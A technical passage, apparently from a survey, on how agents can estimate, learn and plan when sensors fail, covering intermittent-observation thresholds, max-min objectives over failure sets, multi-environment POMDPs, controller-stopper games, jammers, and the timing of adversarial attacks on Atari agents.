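Sinopoli and colleagues study a sensor whose reading arrives with probability $\lambda$ at each step, independently of the other steps. Their agent tracks the state with a Kalman filter, which computes the exact belief for a linear system with Gaussian noise. When no reading arrives, the filter simply predicts. They prove that for an unstable system there is a critical arrival probability, at or below which the average error variance can grow without limit. For a single number with $|a|>1$ it is

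$$\lambda_c=1-\frac{1}{a^2}.$$

This gives 0.31 for $a=1.2$ and 0.75 for $a=2$. For systems with several components, replacing $a$ with the largest eigenvalue of the dynamics gives a lower bound on the threshold. The bound is exact in some cases, such as when only one eigenvalue is unstable.

The threshold arises because the chance of $n$ missing readings in a row shrinks as $(1-\lambda)^n$, while the variance after them grows like $a^{2n}$. The average variance stays finite only if $(1-\lambda)a^2<1$. In a simulation by Sinopoli and colleagues, a small increase in $\lambda$ across the threshold reduced the error by a factor of about a thousand. A permanent failure with no other sensor to compensate corresponds to $\lambda=0$, which is below the threshold for every unstable system.

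The limit applies to control as well as to estimation. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) shows that even the optimal controller fails to stabilise the system when the probability that a sensor reading arrives is below a critical value. If motor commands can also be lost, they have their own threshold. Above both thresholds, the best controller treats the mean of its belief as the true state, provided it knows which of its commands arrived. This shortcut works because the system is linear and the penalty is quadratic. It fails on the ledge because there is a sudden drop on one side.

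Assuming independent losses is optimistic, since real outages often last for many steps. For the two-state chain of failures and recoveries, Hespanha and Mesquita, in *Networked Control Systems*, give a condition for keeping the average squared error finite. In a broad class of linear systems, the chance of recovery at each step has to exceed $1-1/a^2$, where $a$ is again the largest eigenvalue, regardless of how often the sensor works overall. The sensor with long outages in the traffic-signal study works most of the time, but its chance of recovery is only 0.5% per step, so it could keep the error finite only if $|a|$ were below about 1.0025.

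The threshold also depends on how we measure error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) shows that the average absolute error is finite when the arrival probability is above $1-1/|a|$, which is 0.17 for $a=1.2$. Between 0.17 and 0.31, the average absolute error is finite but the average squared error is infinite. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) proves that the variance settles into a stable long-run distribution for any arrival probability above zero, even when that distribution has an infinite average.

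So the agent's estimate does not suddenly become useless below the threshold. When each reading has a 0.25 probability of arriving, the estimate is often reasonably good. But at about 6% of steps, the agent has gone at least ten steps without a reading, and these rare long gaps dominate the average. For a robot that breaks when it strays too far, the chance of such a gap probably matters more than either average.

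### Learning to act on old information

All of this assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues study how quickly an agent can learn to act well when it has to estimate them from incomplete experience. In one version, each observation of the state and reward arrives late. In the other, each observation may go missing independently of the others, and the agent knows when this happens. In both, the agent chooses an action based on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since, which is all it needs to compute its belief about the current state.

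When observations are delayed, the agent only has to learn the one-step transition probabilities and how the delays behave, because the environment still moves one step at a time. It can then calculate what a longer sequence of actions would do. Treating each combination of last observed state and later actions as a separate state would make learning impractical. With 20 states, five actions and ten steps, there could be about 195 million combinations.

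The researchers measure success by regret, the total return an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy that has the same limited observations. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $K$ the number of episodes. For delays of fewer than $D$ steps, with $D\le H$, the regret after many episodes is at most of order

$$D^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3SAK},$$

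ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, so a hundred times as many episodes make it ten times smaller. Learning with full observation has the same dependence on $S$, $A$ and $K$. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $H\sqrt{DSAK}$ in every environment, so longer delays do make learning harder.

Missing observations are worse because the agent never recovers them. If each observation arrives with probability at least $\lambda_0$, and $\lambda_0$ is small, the bound is of order $\lambda_0^{-2}\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$. The factor $\lambda_0^{-2}$ appears because the agent learns about a transition only when it sees two states in a row. A second algorithm has a bound of order $H^4\sqrt{SAK}$ for large $K$, but it needs an arrival probability above $1-1/A$, which is 80% with five actions. This bound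 grows more slowly with $S$ but faster with $H$, so, ignoring constants and $\lambda_0$, it improves on the first only when $S$ exceeds $H^5$, or 100,000 states for a ten-step episode.

An agent with low regret can still do worse than it would with working sensors. Chen and colleagues study that gap separately, for delays. The gap is zero if transitions are deterministic, because the agent can work out where it is. Otherwise, one extra step of delay can make a large difference. In one of their examples, the right action at one crucial moment depends on the initial state. With a delay of $d$ steps, the agent learns that state just in time and loses nothing, but with a delay of $d+1$ it has to guess between two actions and is wrong half the time. In a simulated 20-state chain, the gap at the longest constant delay was 0.21 when moves went as intended 99% of the time, and 0.33 when they did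 so 80% of the time.

These guarantees do not cover a permanent failure, after which the agent never sees the full state again. Liu and colleagues explain that learning in a general POMDP can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, but they prove that far fewer are enough if the observations reveal a little about every hidden state. In practice, an agent can often avoid this worst case by learning its transition probabilities in a simulator or before the failure, while every sensor works. It then mainly has to solve the planning problem, which Chen and colleagues note is NP-hard even with a constant delay.

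### A second policy that needs no sensors

Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, avoid planning after the failure by training a policy that never uses sensors. Their agent learns two policies together. The feedback policy, $\pi_{\text{FB}}$, chooses actions from the current state $s$, while the feedforward policy, $\pi_{\text{FF}}$, uses only the history of past actions, $h$. During training the agent draws its actions from a mixture,

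$$\pi(a\mid s,h)=c\,\pi_{\text{FB}}(a\mid s)+(1-c)\,\pi_{\text{FF}}(a\mid h),$$

where the weight $c$ favours whichever policy is more certain of its action. The feedback policy learns first, since it can see the state. The training objective includes a penalty for differences between the two policies, which gradually passes the feedback policy's skill to the feedforward one.

On a simulated pole-balancing task with working sensors, 25 of 30 training runs succeeded. In the other five, the feedforward policy abruptly changed in the wrong direction after about 80 episodes, and the penalty then made the feedback policy follow it. Training a feedforward policy for use when sensors fail can therefore harm the feedback policy that the agent uses when they work.

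Kobayashi and Yoshizawa also trained a snake robot with eight joints to move straight ahead. A built-in rhythm produced the snaking motion, and the policies adjusted only the stiffness of the joints. A camera tracked a marker on the robot's head. With the camera working, the feedback and feedforward policies ended only a few centimetres apart. The researchers then made marker detection fail in part of the camera's view, returning a constant false position. The robot drifted off course under the feedback policy and had not recovered by the goal, while the feedforward policy's actions were unaffected.

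In this single demonstration, the researchers ran each policy separately and did not test whether the mixture would switch to the feedforward policy by itself. It might not, because the weight depends on each policy's certainty, and a feedback policy's certainty can be high even when the sensor reading is false. With a failure indicator, the switch would only require setting $c$ to zero.

The feedforward policy also does not use the sensors that still work, which here included those in all eight joints. This does little harm when the motion is regular and errors build up slowly. In an unstable task such as balancing a pole, however, small disturbances grow at every step, and the policy cannot correct them because it does not observe them.

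## What does the max-min objective ask for, and can it be solved?

The best response to a sensor failure depends on which sensors have failed, but the agent usually has to learn its policy before anyone knows that. One way to compare policies is by their return under the most damaging failure. Stahlhofen and colleagues write the resulting max-min objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u\in U}\ v_u^\pi(s_0),\qquad U=\{u\subset\{1,\dots,d\}:|u|\le k\}.$$

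Here $s_0$ is the starting state, and $U$ contains every set of at most $k$ of the observation's $d$ components, including the empty set (no failure). The agent lacks the components in $u$ from the first step onward.

### The order of moves

The designer first fixes the policy $\pi$. The adversary then picks the failure set that gives this policy its lowest return. It picks only once, before seeing where the agent goes.

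The adversary's half of the problem is easier. For a policy without memory and a fixed failure set, the Bellman equation for $v_u^\pi$ from the first section is a system of linear equations, one for each state. The adversary solves it once for each failure set and picks the set with the lowest value at $s_0$. If there are too many states to list, it can run a few episodes with each set and average the returns.

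The amount of computation depends on the number of sets. The table shows this number for Ant, a simulated robot whose observation has 105 components. The last column gives the simulated steps needed to test one policy on every set, assuming ten 1,000-step episodes per set.

| Failure budget | Sets of exactly this size | All failure sets, including the empty one | Steps to test one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
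| 1 | 105 | 106 | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 5,460 | 5,566 | 56 million |
| 3 | 187,460 | 193,026 | 1.9 billion |

Training would have to repeat this test as the policy changes, so checking every set soon becomes impractical.

### Failures that the agent can see

No policy can get more than the post-failure value $V_u(s_0)$ under failure set $u$. A policy's worst-case return is therefore at most the smallest of these values:

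$$\max_\pi\min_{u\in U}v_u^\pi(s_0)\ \le\ \min_{u\in U}\max_\pi v_u^\pi(s_0)=\min_{u\in U}V_u(s_0).$$

On the right-hand side, the adversary moves first, so the designer can fit the policy to the failure. This generally gives the designer an advantage.

The advantage disappears if the symbol $\bot$ marks the missing components from the first step. Different failure sets then never produce the same observation, so the first observation determines $u$, and a single policy can follow the best policy for that $u$. This policy gets $V_u(s_0)$ under every failure set $u$, so the two sides are equal, and preparing for one failure does not lower the return under a different failure or under none.

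In the ledge example, suppose the position sensor can fail only at the start and the robot can see whether it has. The robot takes the ledge for a return of 8 if the sensor works and the corridor for a return of 4 if it doesn't, so the max-min value is 4.

Losing more sensors can never raise $V_u(s_0)$, so to calculate the max-min value for visible failures, we only need to check sets of exactly $k$ sensors. Testing a trained policy still requires checking the smaller sets too, because it can do worse with more information, as some of the robot arms did.

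A policy can also be optimal under the max-min objective and still do worse than it could outside the worst case. A robot that always takes the corridor gets 5 with the sensor and 4 without it. Its worst-case return of 4 is the best possible, so it counts as optimal even though it gets 3 less than it could whenever the sensor works. If one failure set makes the task impossible, every policy may have the same worst-case return, and the objective can't distinguish between them. A stricter goal is to minimise the largest shortfall, $\max_u[V_u(s_0)-v_u^\pi(s_0)]$. With visible failures, the policy with a separate rule for each set has a shortfall of zero.

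### Where a real conflict comes from

In practice, preparing for one failure can make an agent worse at handling another. One reason is that its network can't represent all the rules it needs. Suppose the two matching sensors from the second section, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each read $x$ when working and zero when failed, and the correct action is $x$. A linear policy $a=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ needs $w_1+w_2=1$ when both sensors work, $w_2=1$ when the first has failed and $w_1=1$ when the second has. No weights meet all three conditions. The best compromise is $w_1=w_2=\tfrac23$, which makes the action wrong by a third of $x$ in every case.

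Giving this policy a failure indicator doesn't help. A linear policy can only use the indicator to add a constant, but the correction needed depends on $x$. A larger network can learn a different rule for each failure set, but it needs enough training on each. If training on Ant is split equally among all 106 failure sets for $k=1$, each gets less than 1% of the episodes.

A hidden failure creates a conflict that no network can remove. Suppose a robot has to choose between a left and a right route, exactly one of which is blocked, with equal odds for each. Each route has a sensor that reads 1 if the route is blocked and 0 if it is open. The robot gets a reward of 1 for taking the open route and 0 otherwise. At most one sensor fails, and a failed sensor reads 0.

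With both sensors working, the robot reads either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If it reads (0, 0), the sensor on the blocked side has failed, but the robot doesn't know which side that is. If the failure were visible, the robot would know which zero to ignore.

| Failed sensor | Visible failure, best policy | Hidden failure, go left on (0, 0) | Hidden failure, toss a coin on (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
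| Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The max-min value is 1 if the failure is visible and 0.75 if it is hidden. Always going right on (0, 0) only swaps the last two entries in the third column, so the robot has to randomise to guarantee 0.75. The order of moves also matters when the failure is hidden, because the robot would always get 1 if the adversary had to announce the failed sensor first.

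The adversary can remove this disadvantage by also randomising. If it breaks each sensor half the time, the robot can average at most 0.75 even if it knows those odds. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that this works in general for a finite list of possible environments and a finite number of steps. For failure sets, their result is

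$$\max_\pi\min_{u\in U}v_u^\pi(s_0)=\min_{p}\max_\pi\sum_{u\in U}p(u)\,v_u^\pi(s_0),$$

where $p$ is a probability distribution over failure sets. A hidden failure is an example of what they call a multi-observation POMDP, in which the possible environments differ only in what the agent observes.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that if there are $n$ possible environments, the agent needs to randomise over at most $n$ deterministic policies. These aren't always the best policies for the individual environments. In one example with two environments, randomising between the best action for each guarantees a value of 0.5, while randomising between two other actions guarantees 0.75. When failures are hidden, training one specialist for each failure set and picking among them at random may therefore give a weaker guarantee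 than other policies would.

Even a visible failure causes a conflict if it comes later, because the robot has to choose between the ledge and the corridor before it knows whether the sensor will fail.

### Adversaries that choose again at every step

An intermittent fault or a jamming attack can affect different sensors at different times. Zhang and colleagues analyse an adversary that chooses a new false observation at every step, based on the current state. For a fixed policy, they show that repeatedly applying a Bellman equation with the adversary's minimum inside it converges to the worst-case value. Adapting their equation to masks gives

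$$w^\pi(s)=\min_{u\in U}\sum_a\pi(a\mid m_u(s))\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,w^\pi(s')\Big].$$

An adversary that can change its choice could also keep it the same, so $w^\pi(s_0)$ is never higher than the worst-case return under a permanent failure, and it can be much lower. Suppose an agent makes two left-or-right decisions, each worth 1 if correct and each dependent on a different sensor. If one sensor is missing throughout, the agent gets one decision right and guesses the other, for an average of 1.5. If the adversary can remove the relevant sensor each time, the agent guesses twice and averages 1.

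Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder than evaluating a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that deterministic policies are not always enough, and that sometimes no single memoryless policy is best from every starting state. The objective of Stahlhofen and colleagues has only one starting state, so the second problem doesn't arise. If there are finitely many states and actions and rewards are discounted, a best memoryless policy for that state always exists.

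Zhang and colleagues also limit how much an attack can lower a policy's value. The loss is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D$ is the largest change in action probabilities that the attack can cause, measured by total variation distance. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. Two discounted returns can't differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 1%. A policy that relies on a sensor usually changes its actions far more than that when the sensor disappears.

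*Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that chooses which sensors to query as well as how to move. The attacker sees the true state and the agent's choices before blocking any sensors, and the agent knows which ones are blocked. Because the agent aims to reach a goal with probability one, it only has to track which states are possible, not how likely each one is.

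In their example, the agent has five sensors, A to E, and can query only certain combinations. From one state, its only action leads to one of four next states. It then has to find out which state it is in, because an action that leads to the goal from one can be fatal in another. If the attacker can block any one sensor, the agent can't guarantee success from there.

If one sensor has failed permanently and the agent knows which one, it can still guarantee success. If A has failed, the agent can query B and E. If B has failed, it can query A and C, and if any other sensor has failed, it can query A and B. Each of these pairs distinguishes all four states. The attacker wins only because it picks the sensor after seeing the query.

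Udupa and colleagues show that deciding whether the agent can guarantee success is EXPTIME-complete, which means the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Suilen (2024) notes in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* that the same question is already EXPTIME-complete in an ordinary POMDP, which has no attacker.

An agent can also mistake attacks for random faults, and may then expect a query to get through eventually when the attacker blocks it every time. In *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021) look for situations in which the agent believes it is certain to reach its goal but the attacker is certain to stop it.

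### Uncertain probabilities

Robust POMDPs are a broader class of problems in which the transition or observation probabilities are uncertain. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks them from an allowed set to make the agent's return as low as possible. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best return the agent can guarantee depends on the rules for nature's choice.

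The max-min objective must specify whether nature has to keep its first choice. The choice is fixed for a drone whose dented blade makes it drift by an unknown but constant amount, but it can change for a drone in changing wind. In a small example, the agent can guarantee a value of $66\tfrac23$ if nature's choice is fixed and $65\tfrac12$ if nature can choose again at every step. The two values would be the same if the agent had full observation and the uncertainty were separate for each state and action. They can differ under partial observation because the agent's actions then depend on its memory, and nature can exploit that dependence.

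Another rule determines whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. In a second example, the agent gets 30 if nature sees the action and 150 if it doesn't.

A permanent sensor failure stays the same once it has happened. Many methods for robust POMDPs let nature choose again at every step, so they may produce policies that are too cautious for a permanent failure. These methods suit intermittent faults better.

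### How hard it is to find the best policy

If failures are visible, finding the best policy means solving a separate POMDP for each failure set. Each of these is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite. Brice and colleagues prove that the problem is still PSPACE-complete if the agent doesn't know which of the listed environments it is in. Hiding the failure therefore doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class, although it can take much longer to solve in practice.

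Bovy, Probine and colleagues show how this difficulty depends on the details:

- The problem can be PSPACE-hard even if the agent would have full observation in each environment on its own. Their proof swaps the labels that the agent sees for different states, so it fits miswired sensors better than missing ones.
- If the agent has lost every sensor, the problem is NP-complete. This is still hard, but probably easier than the general case.
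- Suppose the full state is visible with some unknown probability at each step. If that probability is the same in every state, it is enough to plan for the lowest possible value, and the problem is in NP. If it varies between states, the problem can be PSPACE-hard again.
- If the agent may use only policies without memory, apart from a clock, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

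With discounted rewards and no final step, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given return, even for a single POMDP. An approximate answer is still possible because later rewards count for little. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, everything after the first 66 steps changes the return by less than 0.01.

Current exact and near-exact methods handle only small problems. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) combine a standard POMDP solver with a linear program that finds the worst mixture of environments. They tested it on RockSample, in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. On a three-by-three grid with two environments, finding a robust policy took 2.1 times as long as solving every environment separately. The ratio rose to 18 with three environments and 65 with four.

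Their results are more encouraging for uncertain sensors. They tested the method on seven sizes of a wildlife conservation problem. It finished within an hour on five sizes when only the observations were uncertain, but on just two when only the effects of actions were uncertain. Brice and colleagues have since published a faster algorithm, but a robot with continuous states and 193,026 failure sets is still far too large a problem to solve.

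*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy to handle larger problems. Its policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states. The algorithm finds the worst environment for the current controller, improves the controller on it for ten steps, and repeats. To save time, it calculates the parts that several environments share only once. Improving the controller in one environment can make it worse in another, so the algorithm keeps the best version it has found.

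The largest test had about 131,000 environments, which is close to the number of failure sets for Ant with $k=3$, but only 737 states. Other methods could only use samples of ten environments, and the best of them reached 64% of the worst-case return the new algorithm achieved on the full set. With the same samples, the new algorithm reached 91%. The environments in these tests differed in the effects of actions, not in their sensors, but a problem where the sensors differ between environments can be rewritten in the same form.

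### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

Designers often already have a policy and want to know how far they can trust it. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer set the largest acceptable loss of return, $\Delta$. It then calculates the largest $\delta$ such that the policy's loss stays within $\Delta$ even if every observation probability changes by up to $\delta$.

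A larger $\delta$ gives the adversary more options, so the worst-case return can only stay the same or fall. The algorithm can therefore search for $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and ten halvings are enough to find it to within 0.001. At each step it calculates the worst-case return for one value of $\delta$, and how hard this is depends on what the adversary may do. The calculation takes polynomial time if the errors can depend on what the agent has already observed, but the known method can take exponential time if the errors must stay the same throughout. The first kind of adversary is stronger, so the $\delta$ found for it is also safe for the second.

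They explain the difference with a rover that has to decide whether a sandy corridor is passable. It measures the size of the grains, then their texture. The sand is passable only if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose they are large and angular. If the rover gets the size right but the texture wrong, it drives in and gets stuck. If it gets both wrong, it concludes that the grains are small and smooth, and correctly stays out. An adversary with a fixed error rate for texture therefore sometimes helps the rover. One that can take the earlier size reading into account causes a texture error only when that error does harm.

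This method works for tens of thousands of states, but it suits worn or badly calibrated sensors better than dead ones. The changes it allows can't introduce an observation that was impossible in the original model. If that model has no "missing" reading, the resulting $\delta$ doesn't cover a sensor that stops reporting. A designer can partly get around this by including a small chance of a missing reading from the start. If that chance is 1% and the method gives $\delta=0.2$, the policy can tolerate missing readings up to 21% of the time, which still doesn't cover a sensor that fails permanently.

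## When is the worst moment for a sensor to fail?

In the simplest version of the max-min objective, the agent loses its sensors at the first step. Real sensors can fail at any time, and the timing can matter as much as the loss. The robot-arm model π0.5 did much better when its wrist camera went black only after the gripper had closed. Preparing for the worst case requires working out when a failure would do the most harm, which depends partly on where the agent chooses to go.

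### A game between a controller and a stopper

*Cutting Your Losses* (Mguni, 2019) treats the problem as a game between two players. The controller is the agent, which chooses the actions. The stopper is an imaginary adversary that watches the state and chooses when the failure happens. Its strategy is a stopping time $\tau$, a rule for whether to trigger the failure now, based only on what has happened so far. The rule can be "the first time the robot is on the ledge" but not "one step before the robot slips", because the stopper can't see the future.

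The agent collects rewards as usual until the failure. It then receives a final amount, $G(s_\tau)$, which depends only on the state at that moment. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\tau\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^\tau G(s_\tau)\Big].$$

Mguni's own sum also includes the reward at step $\tau$, but the equations for solving the game fit the version above.

For a permanent sensor failure that the agent notices, $G(s)$ is the post-failure value $V_u(s)$. One number per state is enough because the agent still knows its state when the failure happens. If the stopper can also choose which sensors fail, $G(s)$ is the smallest $V_u(s)$ over all failure sets in $U$.

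Mguni solves the game with an operator, written here as $\mathcal T$, that takes a guess $J$ at the value of every state and returns a better guess:

$$\mathcal TJ(s)=\min\Big\{\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big],\ G(s)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if the agent takes its best action and the game continues from the next state. The second is what the agent gets if the sensor fails now. The stopper chooses whichever is lower.

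Applying the operator repeatedly leads to the same answer from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their averages over the next state also differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. Taking the best action, or the minimum with the same $G(s)$, cannot widen the gap. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$, so $\mathcal T$ is a contraction. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds remove more than 99% of the error. Mguni measures the difference by an average of squares, but the argument is simpler and safer with the largest difference.

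The limit, $J^*$, is the value of the game. By always taking the best action according to $J^*$, the controller can guarantee a return of at least $J^*(s)$ from state $s$. The stopper can hold it to that amount by striking at

$$\hat\tau=\min\{t: G(s_t)\le Q^*(s_t)\},$$

where $Q^*(s)$ is the value of going on when $J=J^*$. In other words, the stopper strikes as soon as a failure would leave the agent with no more than it could expect if the game went on. Because each player can guarantee the same amount, it makes no difference which of them has to announce its strategy first. Neither player has to randomise, unlike in the game with hidden failures, because both see the state and the controller's action no longer matters once the stopper strikes.

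Losing a sensor can't raise the best return an agent can achieve. A stopper facing a capable agent therefore gains nothing by never triggering the failure, and it waits only if a worse moment for the agent may be coming.

### What the theory leaves to be done

Mguni mentions sensor failures as a motivation, but the worked example is a robot that loses some of its actuators. After the failure it can use only some of its actions, and $G$ is the best return it can get with those. The same equations apply to sensor failures once $G$ is known, but finding $G$ is much harder because the robot no longer fully sees its state, so it faces a POMDP instead of the ordinary MDP it would face after an actuator failure.

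The paper reports no experiment, but it gives a learning algorithm for unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm approximates $Q^*$ by a weighted sum of fixed features. Mguni bounds the resulting loss of value by a multiple of the smallest error any such sum could achieve. The multiple is about 46 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1,400 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

The algorithm also has a gap that matters here. Its update maximises only the immediate reward, and then uses whichever next state the simulation happened to produce. In the ledge example, the robot's decision at the start is about where each route leads, so this update would miss it. One remedy is to adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every combination of state and action:

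$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\min\big\{\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\,G(s')\big\}-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is the minimum with $G(s')$.

Similar results hold in continuous time. In a companion paper, *Fault-Tolerant Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Time*, Mguni defines a "continuation region" of states in which the value of the game is above the final amount. The stopper strikes when the state first leaves this region. Perninge (2026), in *Feedback Stopping Rules in Path-Dependent Controller-Stopper Games*, proves a similar rule for systems whose future can depend on their whole past, as it might for a machine that wears out. A stopper that sees only how the state develops does as well as one that also sees the controller's actions. This makes the worst case slightly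 less far-fetched, because the surroundings can act as the stopper without any information about the agent's actions, as when a connector shakes loose on rough ground in response to the state alone.

### Solving the ledge example backwards

The ledge example is small enough to solve by hand, starting with the two routes and then working back to the start.

| State | Value of going on | Value if the sensor fails now | Value of the game |
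|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 8 | −46 | −46 |
| Corridor | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Start | 4, by the corridor | 4 | 4 |

On each route, the stopper picks the lower of the return with a working sensor and the post-failure value. The ledge is therefore worth −46 and the corridor 4. If the sensor still works at the start, the robot chooses the corridor, for a value of 4. A failure at the start also leaves it with 4, so the stopper does equally well by causing the failure immediately or waiting until the robot is in the corridor.

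The stopper should wait if the robot heads for the ledge. Striking at the start leaves the robot with 4, because it can still switch to the corridor, but striking on the ledge leaves it with −46. The worst failure therefore comes after the robot has committed to a route it can't manage without the sensor, even though an earlier failure would leave it without the sensor for longer.

This comparison can be made for any agent that follows the best full-observation policy until the failure and then responds as well as possible. Let $V(s)$ be the best return from state $s$ with every sensor working, and let $\ell(s)=V(s)-G(s)$ be the return lost to a failure there. The agent's expected return is then

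$$V(s_0)-\mathbb E\big[\gamma^\tau\ell(s_\tau)\big].$$

The stopper only has to find the moment with the largest discounted loss. In the one-number system with $a=0.8$, the loss is 12.2 in every state, so discounting makes an immediate failure the worst. Discounting also limits how long the stopper should wait for a larger loss. With $\gamma=0.9$, it would pass up a loss of 4 at the start for a loss of 54 on the ledge only if the wait were at most 24 steps.

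### How the agent should act before any failure

When the sensor could fail only at the start, the best policy was to take the ledge whenever the sensor worked. Now that it can fail later, the robot should take the corridor even while the sensor works. This precaution lowers the nominal return from 8 to 5, but it keeps the robot from being on the ledge when the sensor fails. The worst-case return is 4 in both versions.

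The operator produces this behaviour by capping each state's value at its post-failure value. The effect of the cap then spreads back to earlier states. Suppose the calculation begins with the full-observation values of 8 for the start, 8 for the ledge and 5 for the corridor. The first round lowers the ledge to −46, and the corridor and the start to 4. The preferred route is still the ledge, because this round compared the two routes using their old values. The second round uses the new values, and the preferred route changes to the corridor.

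In a longer problem, the low value spreads back one step per round until it reaches a state where the agent can still choose a safer route. If a long one-way path led to the ledge, every state on the path would be worth at most −46, even those where a failure would do no immediate harm. The robot would have to turn away before entering the path.

The ledge is worth −46 whether it takes one step to cross or a hundred, because the stopper needs only one opportunity. The chance of a failure doesn't matter either, so the robot avoids the ledge even if its sensor almost never fails. How bad the failure would be does matter. If the robot fell less than 3.7% of the time after losing its sensor on the ledge, instead of half the time, the ledge would be worth more than 4 even in the worst case, and the robot should take it.

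How cautious the agent should be also depends on how well it will respond to a failure. If the agent will use a worse policy than $V_u(s)$ assumes, $G(s)$ should be the return of that policy. For the unprepared robot, which takes the ledge even without its sensor, $G$ is already −46 at the start, so the stopper can strike immediately and no precaution helps. A better policy for acting without the sensor may let the robot use routes it would otherwise have to avoid.

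A practical approach is therefore to train the post-failure policy first. An engineer could start it from many states in a simulator, average its returns from each, and use these averages as $G$ when training the policy for working sensors. If the estimates are too high, the agent will enter states it should avoid, and if they are too low, it will give up return for no benefit. The estimates need to cover states that the original policy rarely visits, because the agent may go there as a precaution.

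### Spending a limited number of outages

Many faults end on their own, and an attacker who jams a radio link may run out of power. In these cases, the adversary has a limited number of short outages and must decide when to use each.

Gupta, Langbort and Başar (2010), in *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions*, study a jammer that blocks the control signal on its way to a machine. The sensors keep working, and the controller and the jammer both see the full state. They find the best strategy for each side. According to their summary in a later paper, *One-Stage Control Over an Adversarial Channel with Finite Codelength*, the jammer should act when the state is above a threshold that depends on the time step and on its earlier jamming. Gupta (2011), in *Control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions*, finds that a threshold rule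 is also best when the state has to stay below a fixed limit.

A simple calculation explains such thresholds. Suppose the one-number system now has Gaussian noise and a penalty of $x^2$ at each step, and the jammer can block a single command. A command that arrives leaves only noise at the next step, so blocking it raises the expected penalty there by $a^2x^2$. The jammer should therefore wait until $x$ is far from zero, but settle for a smaller $|x|$ when few steps remain.

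| Chances left, including this one | Block if the distance from zero is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.36 |

The jammer loses nothing by acting on its last chance. With two chances left, waiting is worth $a^2$ on average, because the next state will be pure noise with an average square of 1. Acting now is better only if $x^2$ is above 1. Having two chances is worth $1.48a^2$ on average, so with three left, the threshold for $|x|$ is the square root of 1.48, or 1.22. This is the same comparison between striking now and going on as in Mguni's game.

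Blocking a sensor reading, unlike blocking a command, does harm only if the true state differs from the agent's prediction. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that $x$ will be 5, and the adversary blocks the reading that would confirm it. The agent can still send the right command, so the lost reading does no harm, whereas blocking the command would raise the penalty by $25a^2$. An adversary that sees the true state should therefore wait to block a reading until something has happened that the agent could not predict.

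This case is harder to analyse because the adversary knows more than the agent. A missing reading may also be a clue that something unusual has happened, as when readings are missing not at random. In *A dynamic transmitter-jammer game with asymmetric information* (2012), the jammer instead lacks information, because it can tell whether a transmission is taking place but can't see the state the transmitter is sending. The transmitter's best strategy uses a threshold, and under certain conditions the jammer randomises.

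### Choosing when to attack a trained agent

An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible attack schedules, so researchers who attack trained agents usually use simpler rules to choose when to attack. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made small changes to the images seen by agents playing five Atari games. They attacked only when the agent's highest action probability exceeded its lowest by more than a chosen amount. In Pong, this difference is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when the ball is far away. Attacking at about a quarter of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking at every step.

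The rule detects moments when the next action seems to matter a lot. It suits brief disturbances but can miss a permanent failure whose effects build up slowly. It also depends on the agent's confidence being justified.

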